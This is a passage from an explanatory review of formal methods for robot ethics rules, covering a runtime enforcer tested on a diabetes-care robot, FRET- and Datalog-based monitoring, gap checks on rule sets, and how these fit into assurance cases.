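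In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a system that enforces a whole rule set. Their example is a robot that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme at a rehabilitation centre. The robot's nine rules are written as an abstract state machine, a formal model made of "if condition then update" steps that a computer can run. When the situation changes, a monitor sends the new conditions to the enforcer, which runs the model to work out what the rules now require. The robot then does that instead of what it had planned.

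In 750 tests with random conditions, the enforcer always chose the response the rules required. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. De Sanctis and colleagues also tried artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, where each basic rule and each exception counts as one clause. The model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but this matters little for rule sets of realistic size.

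These tests ran on a small robot with simulated sensor readings. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot, but that prototype doesn't implement time limits yet, so it couldn't enforce R2's 20-minute ban.

A gap in the rules couldn't have made any of the 750 tests fail, because the correct answer in each test was whatever the rules required. The exercise rule is an example. It applies when a patient isn't exercising during a training session, and its exceptions work out as follows:

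| Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem from the exercises? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Either | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient on screen how to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

The first row includes the case of a patient who completes every repetition but injures a knee. The rule requires the robot to show the next exercise, and a perfect enforcer would ensure that it did. Under N-Check's grouping of exceptions, any physical problem would suspend the session instead.

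De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid stopping a session when a patient only lacks motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main software. That could work, but the enforcer's instructions override the robot's existing plans, so the engineers would have to make sure that those instructions don't also override an emergency response.

De Sanctis and colleagues list an incomplete rule set as one way for a robot to reach an unacceptable state that it can't recover from. To find missing rules, they interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods. One suggested a rule for patients who complain during exercise. The academics had to spot any missing rules by reading, so a gap check could supplement interviews like these.

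### Monitoring with FRET

A monitor reports violations but doesn't prevent them. Engineers can build a monitor for SLEEC rules using FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which translates requirements from structured English into temporal logic. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robot-assisted dressing, reports that engineers have applied FRET in aerospace, robotics and medical devices. FRET's language has a field for probability, which SLEEC rules lack.

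FRET also lets engineers file detailed requirements under a general one, but this creates no logical link between them. An engineer could put R1 and R2 under "protect the user's privacy", and FRET would not check whether they protect it. A gap check can test whether they do once somebody has written the loss of privacy as a concern.

Mirani, in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* (2025), extends FRET to accept SLEEC rules. From each rule, the extension generates a formula in temporal logic and a program in Datalog, a logic programming language. The program works out what the rules require from the sensor readings and compares this with what the robot does. For a duty to call support, it contains the line

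```
violation_of_callSupport() :- callSupport(), !observed_callSupport().
```

Here ":-" means "if" and "!" means "not", so there is a violation if the rules require a call and the monitor hasn't observed one. The extension is a proof of concept in which every duty takes effect immediately, so it can't yet represent the 30 minutes in R1.

A monitor like this can't detect a harm that the rules allow. If the robot opens the curtain unasked while the user is undressed, the nursing-home rule requires nothing, so the monitor reports no violation. A team could detect such harms by monitoring its concerns as well as its rules. A monitor for C2 would raise an alarm whenever the curtain opened while underDressed was true, whether the fault lay in the rules, the design or the software. It would still depend on the sensors and would raise the alarm only after the curtain had opened.

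### What the check adds to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, such as being safe enough to use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate part of producing this evidence. Engineers write requirements from templates, and a program turns them into formal statements. Model checkers and a theorem prover check these against a RoboChart model, and the results go into the assurance case as evidence.

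This evidence is about whether the software meets its requirements. The gap check could support a different claim, that the requirements prevent the harm. Yan and colleagues use a common notation for assurance cases, the Goal Structuring Notation, and a gap check on the curtain rules could fit into it like this:

| Element | Entry for the curtain robot |
|---|---|
| Goal | The rules prevent the robot from opening the curtain in the 20 minutes after the user starts undressing |
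| Context | The version of the rules, the definitions of events and measures, and the accepted links between names |
| Evidence | The UNSAT result for C1, with a checked proof that uses only R2 |
| Assumption | The robot registers every start of undressing |
| Justification | Why the group considers 20 minutes long enough |

The history of the rules is also worth recording. The trace for R1 alone shows why the group added R2 and what behaviour would become possible again if someone deleted it. The record should include the concerns the group dismissed as spurious, with its reasons, because an outside reviewer may disagree. Silva Junior and colleagues recommend recording what stakeholders decide in negotiations, and why, so that others can audit and reassess those decisions. They leave assurance mechanisms to future work.

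The gap check can't support every claim in the case. Yan and colleagues' sample argument rests on the assumption "All hazards have been identified". The equivalent assumption here is that the group has written down every concern that matters, and finding no gaps doesn't establish that. Calinescu and colleagues call for formal criteria for deciding when stakeholders can stop, but don't propose any.

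Evidence can also go out of date. Yan and colleagues point out that teams often change a system without verifying it again, so the assurance case may describe an older version. Their method can rerun the verification automatically unless the requirements change, in which case somebody has to rewrite those by hand. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer makes this problem more pressing for rules because it accepts a new rule set while the robot is running, so a team should rerun the gap check before uploading one.

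Some standards require assurance cases, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and the UK Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-55, according to Yan and colleagues. Testing behaviour rules for gaps could supply some of the evidence for an assurance case, but requiring the case doesn't amount to requiring the test. Similarly, Mirani points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show that they comply but doesn't explain how to check compliance.

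There is little evidence that the gap check has been used on deployed robots. In the N-Check study, Feng and colleagues classed one of their nine systems, the home-care robot, as deployed. That robot appears to be ALMI, which Calinescu and colleagues describe as a prototype and show in photographs of a demonstration where the user's fall was simulated. De Sanctis and colleagues reviewed the earlier SLEEC tools, including LEGOS-SLEEC, and concluded that they had not yet carried the rules into the implementation and operation of autonomous systems. None of these papers describes a robot in everyday use whose makers relied on the gap check.
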